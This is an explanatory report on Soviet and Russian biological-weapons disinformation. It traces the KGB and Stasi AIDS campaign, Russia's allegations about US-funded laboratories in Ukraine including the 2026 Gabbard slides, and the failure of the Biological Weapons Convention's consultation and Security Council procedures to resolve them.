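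Selvage and Nehring use what Stasi officers told the Bulgarians at the time, which is better evidence than Bohnsack's memory. In a plan dated 3 September 1986, the Stasi's disinformation department promised a "scientific study" that would prove AIDS was American. The plan's aims included "to strengthen anti-American sentiments in the world" and to stir up political controversy inside the United States. The study was clearly the Segals'. The department's deputy head, Wolfgang Mutz, hinted that the Stasi had helped to photocopy and distribute the Harare brochure, and claimed that the Stasi had attracted Segal to the subject.

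On 6 September 1985, the day before the KGB's telegram, a Stasi officer who handled scientific intelligence opened a file on protecting East German geneticists and AIDS researchers from foreign spies. By the following summer he had registered one or both of the Segals as contacts, under the codename "Diagnosis". His section gave Jakob at least one piece of advice on the study before Harare, though nobody knows whether Jakob followed it. In 2013, Geissler and Sprinkle had instead interpreted the registration as an old one that could not have concerned AIDS.

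They think Mutz was boasting. The Stasi had promised the Bulgarians "complete documentation" that it apparently had not brought, and had described cooperation with the health ministry that left no trace in the ministry's archives. *Were our critics right about the Stasi?* (2019) again concludes that the Stasi's efforts were "late, limited, inept, and inconsequential". It adds that a German appeal court found their earlier analysis persuasive in 2017, when a filmmaker sued over the suggestion that the Stasi had helped to pay for a documentary. The case concerned only that film, which featured the Segals and appeared on West German television in 1989, so the ruling does little to establish how the campaign began.

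Boasting by the Stasi cannot explain all the evidence of its involvement, because the KGB told the Bulgarians in its 1987 telegram that it had been working on AIDS with its East German colleagues since 1985. The KGB had no obvious reason to exaggerate their part, but it did not say what they had done. About 90 per cent of the files of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch disappeared in 1989 and 1990, including the one on "Denver", and researchers have never had access to the KGB's foreign intelligence archive.

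On the surviving evidence, the Stasi probably encouraged and helped circulate a theory that Segal sincerely believed and would have promoted anyway. Nobody has produced a document showing that the Stasi or the KGB told him what to think. His sincerity is therefore not evidence that the KGB believed the theory. Some people who spread a false charge may believe it completely, and they are likely to be the most persuasive.

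### The Soviet retreat

The Reagan administration had set up an interagency team, the Active Measures Working Group, to expose Soviet forgeries and planted stories. From the mid-1980s the group gave the AIDS story special attention. In October 1987 the State Department released a report on Soviet influence operations with the *Pravda* cartoon on its cover. When Secretary of State George Shultz met Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow on 23 October, Gorbachev waved the report and complained about it. Shultz answered with a list of American grievances that ended with the AIDS story. A week later *Izvestia*, the Soviet government's newspaper, printed an article in which two prominent Soviet scientists disavowed the charge, and one of them said he had protested against it before.

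Embarrassment was probably only one reason. AIDS had reached the Soviet Union, and according to East Carolina University's account, Soviet doctors now needed accurate information about it. The United States was a leader in AIDS research, so it could offer or withhold scientific cooperation. Signs of how this worked survive from East Germany, whose foreign ministry kept a file on AIDS control and the United States from 1987 to 1989. The file includes a memorandum on "Professor Segal". Senior Stasi officers had also begun to worry that his theory would harm East Germany's reputation as a serious scientific country.

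Stasi disinformation officers were still meeting with the Bulgarians to discuss the story in 1988 and 1989, after others had stopped spreading it. At the last of these meetings, they tried to interest the Bulgarians in taking the story over.

In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, head of the Russian foreign intelligence service that succeeded the KGB's, acknowledged the campaign. *Izvestia* reported him as saying that the articles about an American plot "were fabricated in KGB offices". Intelligence chiefs rarely admit such things about their own services, and the admission is strong evidence that the KGB knew it was lying. It does not establish who wrote the *Patriot* letter, and it adds nothing to what is known about Segal's role.

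### What the Soviet Union was hiding

Geissler and Sprinkle count deflecting attention from the Soviet Union's own secret weapons programme among the effects of the AIDS campaign. Moscow had reason to want this, because the United States was accusing it over the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, but the motive is an inference. The aims that the KGB and the Stasi gave the Bulgarians concerned only opinion abroad and trouble for the United States. The fact that they didn't mention the weapons programme proves little either way, because the officers who planted the stories may not have known about it.

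In *How U.S. Bioweapons in Ukraine Became Russia’s New Big Lie*, Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the Soviet germ weapons programme, recounts how the two countries toured each other's facilities at the end of the Cold War. The Americans were surprised at how extensive the Soviet programme was. The Soviet weapons scientists found that there was no active American programme and realised that they had been lied to. Some of the Soviet officials who repeated the AIDS story may therefore have sincerely believed that the Pentagon was still making germ weapons, even though the KGB had invented the claim that it made AIDS.

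### Ebola, Georgia and other reuses

The story kept circulating after both the disavowal and the admission. In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki and his health minister came to believe several conspiracy theories about AIDS they had found on the internet, including the one about Fort Detrick. Their government delayed effective drugs, and Selvage cites one estimate that the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths. Mbeki had other sources for his doubts, so nobody can say how much the KGB was to blame. Surveys in the United States and South Africa do link belief in such theories with less testing and treatment.

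Russian generals soon revived even older charges. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021), a chronology by Leitenberg, records that Stanislav Petrov, the head of the army's chemical and biological troops, repeated a version of the Korean War allegation in 1998. Another general, Valentin Yevstigneev, blamed foreigners for the Colorado beetles on Russian potatoes. East Germany and Poland had used the beetle story against the United States in the 1950s but publicly ridiculed it after 1990.

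Russia's admission that the AIDS charge was false made it harder to repeat, but Russian outlets sometimes did. In February 2018 the French edition of Sputnik, a Russian state news service, cited Segal's theory in an article about American military bases. More often, Selvage and Nehring observe, Russian outlets told a similar story about a different disease. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, they promoted a theory that the United States, Britain and the former apartheid government of South Africa had engineered the virus to kill black Africans. When Selvage pointed out the resemblance to the AIDS campaign in an interview with Voice of America, the Russian broadcaster RT put the video on its own website, along with many comments that repeated the Ebola story.

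In 2018, the year foreign experts visited the Lugar Center in Georgia, Russian media reported that the laboratory was testing biological weapons. They said that the tests had infected many Georgians and that the diseases might spread to Russia. Selvage and Nehring saw a similarity to the 1983 *Patriot* letter, which alleged that the United States was running secret experiments in Pakistan and that AIDS was about to invade India. Both the laboratory in Lahore and the Lugar Center existed, but the Pentagon funded only the Lugar Center.

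## What did Russia allege about laboratories in Ukraine, and what was true in it?

As in Georgia, the Pentagon did pay for work at laboratories in Ukraine. On 29 August 2005 the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry signed an agreement to stop the spread of pathogens, technology and expertise that could be used to make biological weapons. Its title includes the words "biological weapons" because the two governments wanted to prevent them. A Russian diplomat was still citing the agreement at the UN in October 2026.

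### What the United States paid for

Ukraine had inherited collections of dangerous microbes from the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) says its priorities in Ukraine are to gather and secure these microbes and to help the country detect and report outbreaks. Ukrainian ministries and institutes ran the laboratories, and the United States paid for construction, security upgrades and training. DTRA says it sponsors no gain-of-function research or experiments on people. Individual laboratory projects cost about $1.7 million to $3.5 million, according to Fox News' *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified data on US-funded foreign biolabs*.

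Counts of the laboratories vary. Tulsi Gabbard, who later became intelligence director, spoke in 2022 of 25 to 30, and Russia counted 30 in 14 towns. DTRA's total of 46 includes other facilities as well as laboratories. "Support" is also used loosely and can mean a new building or a training course.

Little of this was secret. Zanders found that many of the project descriptions, including funding and contractors, had been on public websites for years. These included the sites of the US embassy in Kyiv and the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, a multinational body that funds civilian research by former weapons scientists. Congress had discussed the funding in open hearings, and the scientists had published their results. In January 2022 the United States also released fact sheets and videos with figures, according to *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a briefing from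 the Bioweapons Disinformation Monitor.

### From online articles to the Defence Ministry

The charge against Ukraine began several years after the agreement, in October 2013, when an online article attacked the construction of a high-containment laboratory near Merefa, outside Kharkiv. Its author claimed that the Pentagon was using a global network of such laboratories to move other countries' pathogen collections to the United States for a weapons programme. In November 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, another writer linked the American programme to the Orange Revolution of 2004, in which the pro-Russian presidential candidate was defeated. Both writers described Russia as encircled by American laboratories.

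A Bulgarian journalist, Dilyana Gaytandzhieva, then published articles to support the story, with charts and copies of documents that later appeared in Russia's official case. Zanders thinks some may have come from an anti-plague station in Crimea that had once received EU aid. In 2022 Russia said that many of the documents in its case were classified and that its troops had captured them in Ukrainian laboratories, but at least some of the evidence had been circulating before the troops arrived.

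Governments took up the charge shortly before the war. In October 2021 the Russian and Chinese foreign ministers expressed "serious concerns" about more than 200 American military laboratories abroad, and on 4 February 2022 the two presidents questioned whether the United States was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia invaded Ukraine twenty days later. On 6 March its Defence Ministry said it had found evidence of an "emergency clean-up" to remove traces of a Pentagon-funded military biological programme. The next day it described a network of 30 laboratories.

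The security company Recorded Future, in *Russian State-Sponsored Amplification of Bio Lab Disinformation Amid War in Ukraine* (2022), identified a cohesive state effort to undermine the laboratories. A Chinese spokesman also promoted the story, saying the invasion had "uncovered the secret" of the American laboratories, and the magazine Reason names the Fox News host Tucker Carlson and the podcaster Steve Bannon among the Americans who repeated it.

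### Russia's own case

Russia set out its argument to other BWC members in a short paper in September 2022, *Questions to the United States regarding compliance*. It starts with the Pentagon's role. A US military agency funded the laboratory projects, and some of the money went to laboratories of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Russia read the 2005 agreement as allowing Pentagon representatives to take part in every aspect of the work, requiring Ukraine to send copies of its microbe strains to the United States, and making information about the projects sensitive by default. Russia also complained that the United States had left the foreign projects out of its yearly confidence-building reports.

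Russia then argued that Ukraine's main health problems were diseases such as measles, polio and tuberculosis, while the laboratories studied potential weapons agents. Russia's paper lists 422 storage units of cholera and 32 of anthrax at the Mechnikov anti-plague institute in Odesa. Ukraine had seen no recent mass outbreaks of either disease, so Russia asked what peaceful purpose required so many units.

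Russia also cited two reports, from 2016 and 2017, by the Kherson office of Ukraine's security service. Russia said the officers had warned that the American projects were meant to gain control of laboratories working on pathogens that could be used as weapons.

Some of this deserved an answer, since any government would want to know why a rival's defence ministry was paying for work on anthrax near its border. But the choice of microbes fits the programme's declared purpose. The agreement was about pathogens that could become weapons, so the work concentrated on those, and gathering scattered samples in secure places would be expected to leave a few institutes with large collections. The Odesa collection was also less varied than its 422 units suggest. Russia's paper notes that many tubes held the same strain after different "passages", or rounds of regrowing.

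Counting test tubes also does not show how much anyone could produce, and Russia identifies no production line or munitions at any Ukrainian laboratory in its paper. The Kherson reports, if genuine, show that local security officers distrusted foreigners with access to sensitive sites, but even in Russia's summary, the officers did not report a weapon.

Russia's complaint about missing information is partly right. The United States may have left the projects out of its confidence-building reports, but it told members of the Biological Weapons Convention about them in separate reports on peaceful cooperation, which the treaty also encourages.

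### The destroyed pathogens

Ukrainian scientists were destroying pathogens, and on 6 March Russia alleged that they were doing so to hide illegal work. Zanders explains that they were following advice from the World Health Organization (WHO), because dangerous microbes could have escaped if a laboratory was attacked or if soldiers did not know how to handle the samples. This explanation does not depend on the word of Ukraine or the United States, because WHO itself told Reuters that it had given the advice. The *CRS Ukraine Factsheet*, by the research service of the US Congress, links to the Reuters report of 11 March 2022.

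The destruction of the samples is very weak evidence of guilt, because any responsible laboratory in the path of an army would have destroyed them, just as guilty scientists might have. Nobody can now test the destroyed samples. Gabbard, whom Russian propagandists were promoting as a supporter of their claims, called on 13 March for a ceasefire around the laboratories until someone had secured them and destroyed the pathogens.

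After treating the destruction of microbes as suspicious in March, Russia also found it suspicious in September how many the Odesa institute had stored.

### Birds and bats as carriers

According to Russia's paper, the projects UP-4 and P-781 studied "the possibility to spread dangerous infections" through migratory birds and bats. It states that the animals "can be considered as delivery means" and that the study areas included Ukrainian regions bordering Russia and parts of Russia.

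The phrase about spreading infections could describe a study of how birds carry disease or a plan to use them to carry it. Health and farming authorities need studies of how birds carry disease. American scientists study similar questions in their own country. In June 2026, the Pandora Report reported that researchers were still trying to work out how bird flu passes from wild birds to dairy cattle. The diseases Russia lists for UP-4 include bird flu and Newcastle disease, which mainly threatens poultry. A study of migration would also have to cover both sides of the border because the birds cross it.

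A weapons project would need something more, such as altered strains, releases of infected animals or a way to steer them to a target. Russia's paper describes none of these. Wild birds would also make a poor weapon for Ukraine, since they could just as easily infect Ukrainian farms. Knowing which animals carry which viruses might help an attacker, but so might most research on how diseases spread. The projects, as Russia itself describes them, are consistent with ordinary disease surveillance, and only the word "delivery" suggests anything else.

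### The mosquito-drone patent

The third claim concerns US patent 8,967,029, issued on 3 March 2015, which describes a drone that would carry a container of infected mosquitoes and release them over a target. The patent is real, and the passages Russia quotes are as alarming as Russia suggests. One refers to agents that "could wipe out 100 percent of the enemy troops".

Russia argued that American law requires a complete description of the actual machine, so the container must already exist and someone could manufacture it at once. That does not follow, because an inventor can describe a machine in full without building it, and the US patent office does not normally ask for a working model. A government secretly developing such a weapon would also have little reason to publish the design.

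The weakest part of the claim is its connection with Ukraine. Russia's paper does not name any Ukrainian laboratory that worked on the drone or any American agency that ordered it. Russia did have a narrower legal point. Article IV of the BWC requires members to prevent anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons, so Russia could fairly ask why American officials had approved a patent for something that looked like one. The answer, however, would not show what scientists were doing in Odesa or Kharkiv.

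According to *Allegations against the US and Ukraine*, by September 2022 the UN, independent media and independent experts had found no indication in the evidence Russia presented that the Ukrainian work was anything other than peaceful. The UN's disarmament chief had told the Security Council in March that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but this is limited evidence because no UN inspectors had searched the laboratories.

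### What American officials denied

American officials mostly answered Russia by saying that Ukraine had no weapons laboratories, which was defensible. But some of their statements were easy to mistake for the false claim that Ukraine had no laboratories at all.

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that Ukraine had no biological weapons programme and that "there are no Ukrainian biological weapons laboratories supported by the United States". This was well worded, because it did not rule out US support for other kinds of laboratories. The State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, said that the United States did not own or operate any chemical or biological laboratories in Ukraine. This was true, because Ukrainians ran them, but a listener could easily have concluded that the United States had nothing to do with them.

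On 8 March 2022 Senator Marco Rubio asked Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, whether Ukraine had chemical or biological weapons. She replied that it had biological research facilities and that she was worried Russian troops might try to seize them. She was right about the facilities, but she did not say that Ukraine had no such weapons. The Fox News host Tucker Carlson treated her answer as an admission. Her answer would have been much less useful to him if officials had begun every denial by explaining that the United States helped pay for dozens of laboratories in Ukraine.

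American politicians were often less careful. In her video of 13 March 2022, Gabbard said there were 25 to 30 US-funded laboratories in Ukraine and that they were doing research on dangerous pathogens. Both statements were roughly correct, and her count was if anything low. Ronald Bailey notes in Reason that she did not directly claim the laboratories were developing weapons, though she hinted at gain-of-function experiments. Senator Mitt Romney replied that she was "parroting false Russian propaganda" and telling "treasonous lies", but did not say which of her statements was false. Someone who looked up the laboratories and found that they existed could reasonably have thought Gabbard was right and Romney wrong.

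### The four slides of June 2026

In May 2026 Gabbard returned to the subject as director of national intelligence, announcing an investigation of foreign laboratories. On 12 June, shortly before leaving office, she released what her office called new evidence that the United States had funded more than 120 of them. Her main accusation was a cover-up. In the press release, her office said that "powerful people" had falsely denied that the laboratories existed and had called anyone who disagreed a foreign agent or traitor. It named Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious disease expert, and members of the Biden administration's national security team, but did not quote a denial by any of them.

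The evidence consisted of four slides. One, about a veterinary institute in Kharkiv, came from a draft memo that still had redacted comments in the margins. According to the news site NOTUS, it stated that the Pentagon's funding for the institute was already public, which is hard to reconcile with a cover-up. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine denies biolab claims as Habbard map mislocates Kyiv* (2026) reported that another slide was a map of Ukraine that put Kyiv where Odesa is and included a nonexistent city called "Cherniv". The other two slides carried charts and figures under the logo of an American intelligence office. Pandora Report traced their contents to US budget data and an American company's work, and agreed with the activist Laura Loomer that both slides had come directly from a Russian disinformation briefing.

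The Kharkiv memo contained a real concern, but the press release altered its warning about Russia. The memo mentioned safety deficiencies in areas where staff handled *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people. The EurAsian Times quotes its judgement that the institute probably held some dangerous pathogens and remained vulnerable to "long-standing Russian information operations, seizure, or damage". The press release changed this to "Russian attack, seizure, or damage", which left out that the analysts expected Russia to use the institute for propaganda.

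Gabbard's supporters say there were legitimate questions about the laboratories and that critics dismissed the people who asked them (Macias, 2026, *Gabbard says declassified biolab records validate concerns previously dismissed as misinformation*). This argument does not depend on there having been a weapons programme. Romney's reply is a good example of the dismissal they complain about. They are also right that the laboratories existed, that American money supported them and that some held dangerous microbes in what became a war zone. But the United States had published most of these facts itself before the slides appeared.

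The critics found no evidence of a weapons programme in the slides. Pandora Report added that none of the material came from a finished intelligence report or supported Gabbard's allegations. Al Mauroni, a former Pentagon biodefence official, called the release a "nothing burger". The Canadian monitoring group DisinfoWatch argued that the danger was that Gabbard's office had arranged true details to support Russia's false conclusion.

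Some of the criticism was also careless. Raymond wrote that the declassified material did not mention US funding, but NOTUS found a statement about Pentagon funding on the first page. NOTUS reported that Gabbard had presented the documents as support for the theory that the United States secretly funded bioweapons manufacturing. Her press release does not make that claim, but refers to hazardous pathogens and, "in some cases", gain-of-function research. Those claims still needed evidence that the slides did not provide, but her supporters could cite either error as proof that the critics had not read the release.

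### How Moscow used the release

Russia responded within a week. On 19 June Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands its radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, said others had dismissed Russia's claims as disinformation, but the American documents had changed the situation. According to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), he cited a map of laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax, Ebola and other diseases. This was apparently the map that showed Kyiv in the wrong place. The Defence Ministry called the documents further evidence that Ukraine had broken the BWC. Six days later the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said she hoped the United States would "finally dare to disclose all the existing facts", according to Sputnik's *Russia Hopes for Concrete Moves From US on Biolabs* (2026).

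If Loomer and Pandora Report are right about where two of the slides came from, Russia was citing its own briefing as American confirmation. The KGB had done much the same in 1985 with claims from *Patriot*, a New Delhi newspaper, but an American intelligence director is a far more useful source to Moscow.

Some of Russia's allies also changed their account of their earlier claims. A host on the Belarusian television channel ONT announced that the documents had confirmed what Belarusian media had reported earlier. But Belarus Files' *Antifake / Factcheck 26 June* (2026) points out that in 2022 those media had reported weapons development as well as laboratories. The documents supported only the part about laboratories, which no well-informed person had disputed.

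In early October 2026, Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a large Russian state research centre, said that American specialists had gained access to pathogen collections across the former Soviet Union and that the research might have military uses. The tabloid Life.ru (2026) reported his remarks and Ukraine's reply that its cooperation with the United States concerned infectious disease, diagnostics and laboratory safety.

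On 20 October Konstantin Vorontsov, a senior Foreign Ministry official for arms control, raised the charge again in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. He said an analysis of the laboratories' projects showed that "components" of biological weapons had been, or were still being, developed near Russia's borders. The state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported his view that Gabbard's "admission" only confirmed that Russia's complaints were well founded.

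Vorontsov's most specific claim was that the United States had directly labelled a laboratory at the Mechnikov institute in Odesa as a place for "storage of bioweapons". RIA Novosti's report on 21 October cites Gabbard's briefings as the basis but does not identify the page. The closest wording is on a slide about Ukraine in ODNI's *BIOLAB Slides* (2026), "Storage of BW Pathogens from Soviet Era", where "BW" stands for biological weapons or warfare. If he meant this line, Vorontsov described old microbes of a kind suitable for weapons as weapons, and left out that they dated from the Soviet era. The purpose of the American programme was to secure those microbes.

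### Answering a charge made of true facts

Most of the facts Russia cited were true, so denying them was a losing strategy. The laboratories existed, the Pentagon helped pay for them, and some stored anthrax and cholera. Scientists destroyed samples and studied diseases in birds and bats, and an American inventor patented a mosquito drone. Russia's claim that all this was meant for weapons was false. A good way to respond is to concede the facts first, with numbers, and then ask what else investigators would expect to find if the purpose were a weapon, such as bulk production, munitions or the deliberate release of infected animals. Russia had captured several of the laboratories and what it said were their papers, but it still had not presented evidence of any of these.

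If the US government acknowledges the laboratories early, people who first hear of them from the government also learn what they are for. Those who instead hear a vague denial and later find the laboratories on an embassy website may decide that the officials lied, and then believe the accuser about the weapons too. This could plausibly explain why some Americans kept believing the charge, though comparing audiences who had heard different denials would test this better.

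Careful answers do not always stop a false allegation, however. The United States published its figures before the invasion, and Russia made the charge anyway. Matt Field, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told NOTUS that when the theory spread under President Biden, the government at least tried to explain and defend the programme. But in 2026 the government's own intelligence director cast doubt on the programme, which makes any later American denial harder to believe.

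It is also unclear what answer Russia would accept. In its 2022 paper, Russia wrote that the United States had confirmed Russia's claims by being secretive and ignoring Russia's questions. In October 2026, Vorontsov said that an American disclosure also confirmed them.

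## Why could international procedures not settle the Ukraine allegations?

In 2022 Russia pursued its allegations through both procedures that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) offers a member that suspects a breach. It called a meeting of members under Article V, then made the first complaint by any country to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Neither procedure produced a finding for or against the allegations. Governments decide the outcome in both, and in this dispute Russia and the United States could each block a result.

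### How Articles V and VI work

Under Article V, members agree to consult one another about problems with the treaty. A worried government can begin by writing to the government it suspects. If the answer does not satisfy it, it can request a formal consultative meeting, which every member may attend. Britain, Russia and the United States convene the meeting as the treaty's depositaries, the governments that look after it. In 2022 the conveners therefore included both the accuser, Russia, and one of the accused, the United States.

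At the meeting, the accuser presents its case, the accused replies and other members comment. Nobody inspects a laboratory or tests a sample. The members then try to agree on an outcome by consensus, which means that no country actively objects. An accused state is unlikely to accept a finding of guilt, and an accuser that has brought its case to a meeting has little reason to accept a finding of innocence. Either can block an outcome by objecting, however many other countries agree.

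Under Article VI, a member can complain to the Security Council and must supply "all possible evidence confirming its validity". The Council may then open an investigation, and members must cooperate with it. The treaty does not specify who would investigate or how. A Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Russia and the United States are both permanent members, so each can block an investigation that the other requests.

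### The Cuban precedent

The only earlier formal consultative meeting took place in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of releasing crop pests from an aircraft. It was also inconclusive, although Cuba's charge was simpler than Russia's because it concerned a single release of a known insect over Cuba's own territory. DNA analysis might have shown where the insects came from, but Article V gave members no way to order it.

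No single test could have settled Russia's allegation, which concerned the purpose of work done over many years at dozens of laboratories in a country that Russia was invading.

The 2022 meeting left a better record than the 1997 one. In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos found more than 70 published working papers from 2022, while only a procedural report and a follow-up letter are officially available from 1997. Cuba did not take its case to the Security Council after the 1997 meeting failed. In 2022, it was among the countries that defended Russia's use of the procedure.

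### The meeting of September 2022

By June 2022 Russia had raised its charge at three formal meetings of the Security Council. On 13 June it sent the United States a diplomatic note asking about the laboratories. The United States answered on 23 June and later said the note had contained no "actual questions". Russia did not consider the answer substantive, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting.

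Delegates met briefly on 26 August to settle procedure and returned from 5 to 9 September. They met in private and kept no summary record. Russia presented its case on the first day, relying mainly on the American funding, the microbe collections and the mosquito-drone patent. It added a claim about a Turkish-made drone that it said could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. Ukraine and the United States replied over two days, and other countries spoke on 7 September. The American delegation later complained that Russia had circulated a draft on the outcome before hearing either reply.

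The meeting drew 89 member states and Syria, which had signed but not ratified the treaty. Lentzos read the available statements and sorted the countries by what they said about the charge.

| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the treaty | 1 (Russia) |
| Denied the charge as the accused | 2 (United States, Ukraine) |
| Supported Russia's right to ask, or said questions remained, without alleging a breach | 8 |
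| Rejected the charge | 42 |
| Supported the treaty and the consultation process without taking sides | 12 |
| Made no public statement | 25 |

According to many reports, 35 countries sided with the United States and 7 with Russia. Lentzos warns that this count makes Russia look less isolated than it was, because none of the seven said that anyone had broken the treaty. Iran, one of the seven, did not even join the others' statement that questions remained.

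The countries that said nothing or stayed away are harder to interpret. More than half of the treaty's members did not attend, which Lentzos takes as a sign of limited interest in dealing with compliance. But some governments may have lacked the staff. At a later BWC meeting, some delegations had just one person available most of the time, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie.

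The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) states, "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome". The members adopted the report by consensus, and in it they agreed that the consultation had fully followed the rules they had set in 1991. Russia, Ukraine and the United States could therefore all accept that the procedure had been correct, even though it had not settled the allegations.

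A majority vote would have gone heavily against Russia, but it would have been a political verdict, because the delegates had only the documents and explanations the parties gave them. Of the 42 countries that rejected the charge, 35 did so through a single European Union statement. A government that already distrusted the West could have dismissed the vote as allies supporting their leader.

### The vote in the Security Council

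On 24 October Russia sent the Security Council a formal complaint with a 310-page dossier, which contained the same information that Russia had presented in September. Russia's draft resolution asked for a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate and report by 30 November. Russia and one of the countries it accused would both have sat on the commission. The draft did not say who would chair it or how it would gather evidence. Mexico said that nobody could realistically expect a report in 28 days.

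On 27 October a senior UN disarmament official told the Council again that the UN knew of no military biological activities in Ukraine, but added that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted for the resolution, Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained. The resolution fell seven votes short of the nine it needed. Even with nine votes it would have failed, because the three countries that voted against it all have a veto.

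The vote of two to three was less close than it looks, because four of the countries that abstained were not undecided about the laboratories. Albania, Ireland, Mexico and Norway had told the Council six days earlier that they found nothing in Russia's evidence to support the charge. Norway also objected that Russia had both made the complaint and drafted the resolution about it.

Lentzos goes further and concludes that thirteen of the fifteen members thought the charge lacked evidence, and that the elected members abstained to protect the treaty and its working methods. Her conclusion fits the four countries well but is weaker for some of the others. Ghana, India and Kenya had been non-committal on 27 October, and Gabon had said that the Council should take the charge seriously and set up an investigation. Lentzos relies partly on eight explanations of vote, too few to cover all ten abstentions.

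No elected member, not even Gabon, was willing to vote for the inquiry Russia proposed. But the abstentions do not establish how many governments thought the charge was false, and they certainly do not mean that ten countries suspected it was true.

The votes against the inquiry hurt the United States, because a country that helps block an investigation of itself can look guilty. American diplomats had made this argument against the Soviet Union in 1952, when it vetoed a Red Cross inquiry into the Korean War charge. In 2022 the United States could have limited the damage by proposing a commission of independent specialists. The war would have made visits difficult, and Russia might have vetoed the proposal, but a veto would have suggested that Russia did not want independent specialists to examine its allegations.

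### What the dispute did to the review conference

Russia took the same charges to the BWC's Ninth Review Conference, which began later that November. Sundelson and colleagues timed the statements about these charges and related matters, and used recordings, drafts and working papers to trace which proposals survived. Two researchers coded transcripts of Russia's statements for how it framed its case.

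The statements took 185 minutes, or 5.5 per cent of the recorded time. Russia used 83.5 of those minutes, and the Western and Eastern European groups together used almost 76. Speakers spent some of the time on procedure and the wording of the final document. Russia and China, the only countries to treat the charges as legitimate, spent 49 minutes doing so, while other speakers spent 45 minutes rejecting them.

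Most of the rejections lasted less than a minute and offered little argument. Only the United States and Georgia spoke against the charges for more than three minutes at a time. Sundelson and colleagues doubt that such short rejections persuaded anyone, because research on correcting false claims suggests that people need a detailed alternative explanation. The United States and Ukraine had given detailed explanations in September, but in a closed meeting.

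The lost time was a small part of the damage. The known total was about one three-hour session out of the thirty scheduled. The real total was probably higher, because six sessions were wholly or partly closed and delegates also talked informally, but even twice as much would have left most of the conference for other business.

The loss of the Final Declaration was more serious. In this part of the final document, members normally review how the treaty has worked since the last conference. Russia insisted on wording that its concerns remained unresolved. The United States, Ukraine and others would record only that Russia had used Articles V and VI. With time running out, the president of the conference cut the whole section, including proposals unrelated to Ukraine.

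Russia also opposed two other proposals, saying that the conference should deal with the alleged violations first. Panama wanted members to consider gender in carrying out the treaty, and France, Senegal and Togo wanted an online platform for sharing advice on laboratory safety and security. When a NATO representative began to criticise Russia's "campaign of disinformation", Russia objected that intergovernmental organisations had no formal right to speak. After the argument, the remaining organisations lost their turn.

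#### What else could explain the result

Russia may have cited the laboratories as a reason to block things it would have blocked anyway. Sundelson and colleagues acknowledge that Russia might have interrupted the NATO speaker regardless of what was said, because of the war. Russia had also called the gender proposal premature on other grounds. The researchers studied only one conference, so they could not compare it with a similar one where nobody made such allegations.

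Earlier conferences had failed to reach agreement even without this dispute. In 2016 members could not agree on a programme of work for the following years and left it to a meeting in 2017. Guthrie writes in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) that Iran used the consensus rule to weaken both the 2016 and 2022 conferences considerably. The Ukraine charges were probably the immediate cause of the missing Declaration, since the deadlock was over how to describe them, but they are a less convincing explanation for the other failures.

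Members at the conference also agreed by consensus to set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and they put verification on its agenda. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, later said that this broke a 21-year deadlock. That agreement makes it hard to argue that the charges paralysed the treaty.

Some of the harm came later, at the 2023 annual meeting in Geneva. Russia refused to adopt the rules of procedure unless they barred intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations from speaking, and it cited NATO's statement from the year before. The chair could not find a compromise, and members held no substantive discussions at that meeting or at the next one, in 2024.

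### Would binding verification have helped?

Russia argued at the review conference that the failure to settle its claims showed an "urgent need" for a legally binding way to verify compliance, and it blamed the United States for the lack of one. Members had begun studying verification in the early 1990s, and in 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible measures, some on site and some remote. Negotiations on a binding protocol followed. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk, and the negotiations collapsed.

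Russia's account of the history is broadly right, and many countries that did not support its allegations also want verification. The twelve countries that took no side in September 2022 said that a verification procedure would resolve the kind of question Russia was raising. Sundelson and colleagues think Russia linked its allegations to verification to make them look more respectable. They still recommend a strong verification system because it could refute unfounded allegations.

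Russia added that the United States was blocking a protocol so that it could continue illegal work abroad. The rejection in 2001 does not support this, since a government can oppose inspections to protect legal secrets or because it thinks they would not work. Sundelson and colleagues point out that the United States has since expressed interest in resuming negotiations, and that Russia ignored this interest.

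Even a formal inspection might not have settled the allegations, because Russia could have rejected its findings. When Georgia mentioned the foreign experts who had visited its Lugar Center in 2018, Russia answered that Western countries set the program for such visits in advance. That is a reasonable objection to a voluntary visit, where the host decides what visitors see, but a weaker one to inspectors with a legal right of access. Russia could still make a similar complaint about any inspectors whose conclusions it disliked, and nothing it did in 2022 suggests that it would refrain.

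Verification is also technically harder for biological weapons than for chemical or nuclear ones. An inspector can compare how much uranium enters and leaves a plant, but bacteria multiply and die, so a missing or extra tube may mean little. In Ukraine, inspectors could have checked for production equipment, munitions and undeclared work, and their report would have been much better evidence than two governments' statements, but they could not have proved that nobody ever intended to misuse the research.

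The benefit of a binding treaty would depend heavily on who approved the inspectors' findings. If every member had to agree, the treaty could end in the same deadlock as the September meeting. Inspectors would need the right to publish their conclusions even when the accuser or the accused objected. Members were still arguing about consensus in 2025. Guthrie noted that the few countries insisting most on it included some that had recently used it to block agreement.

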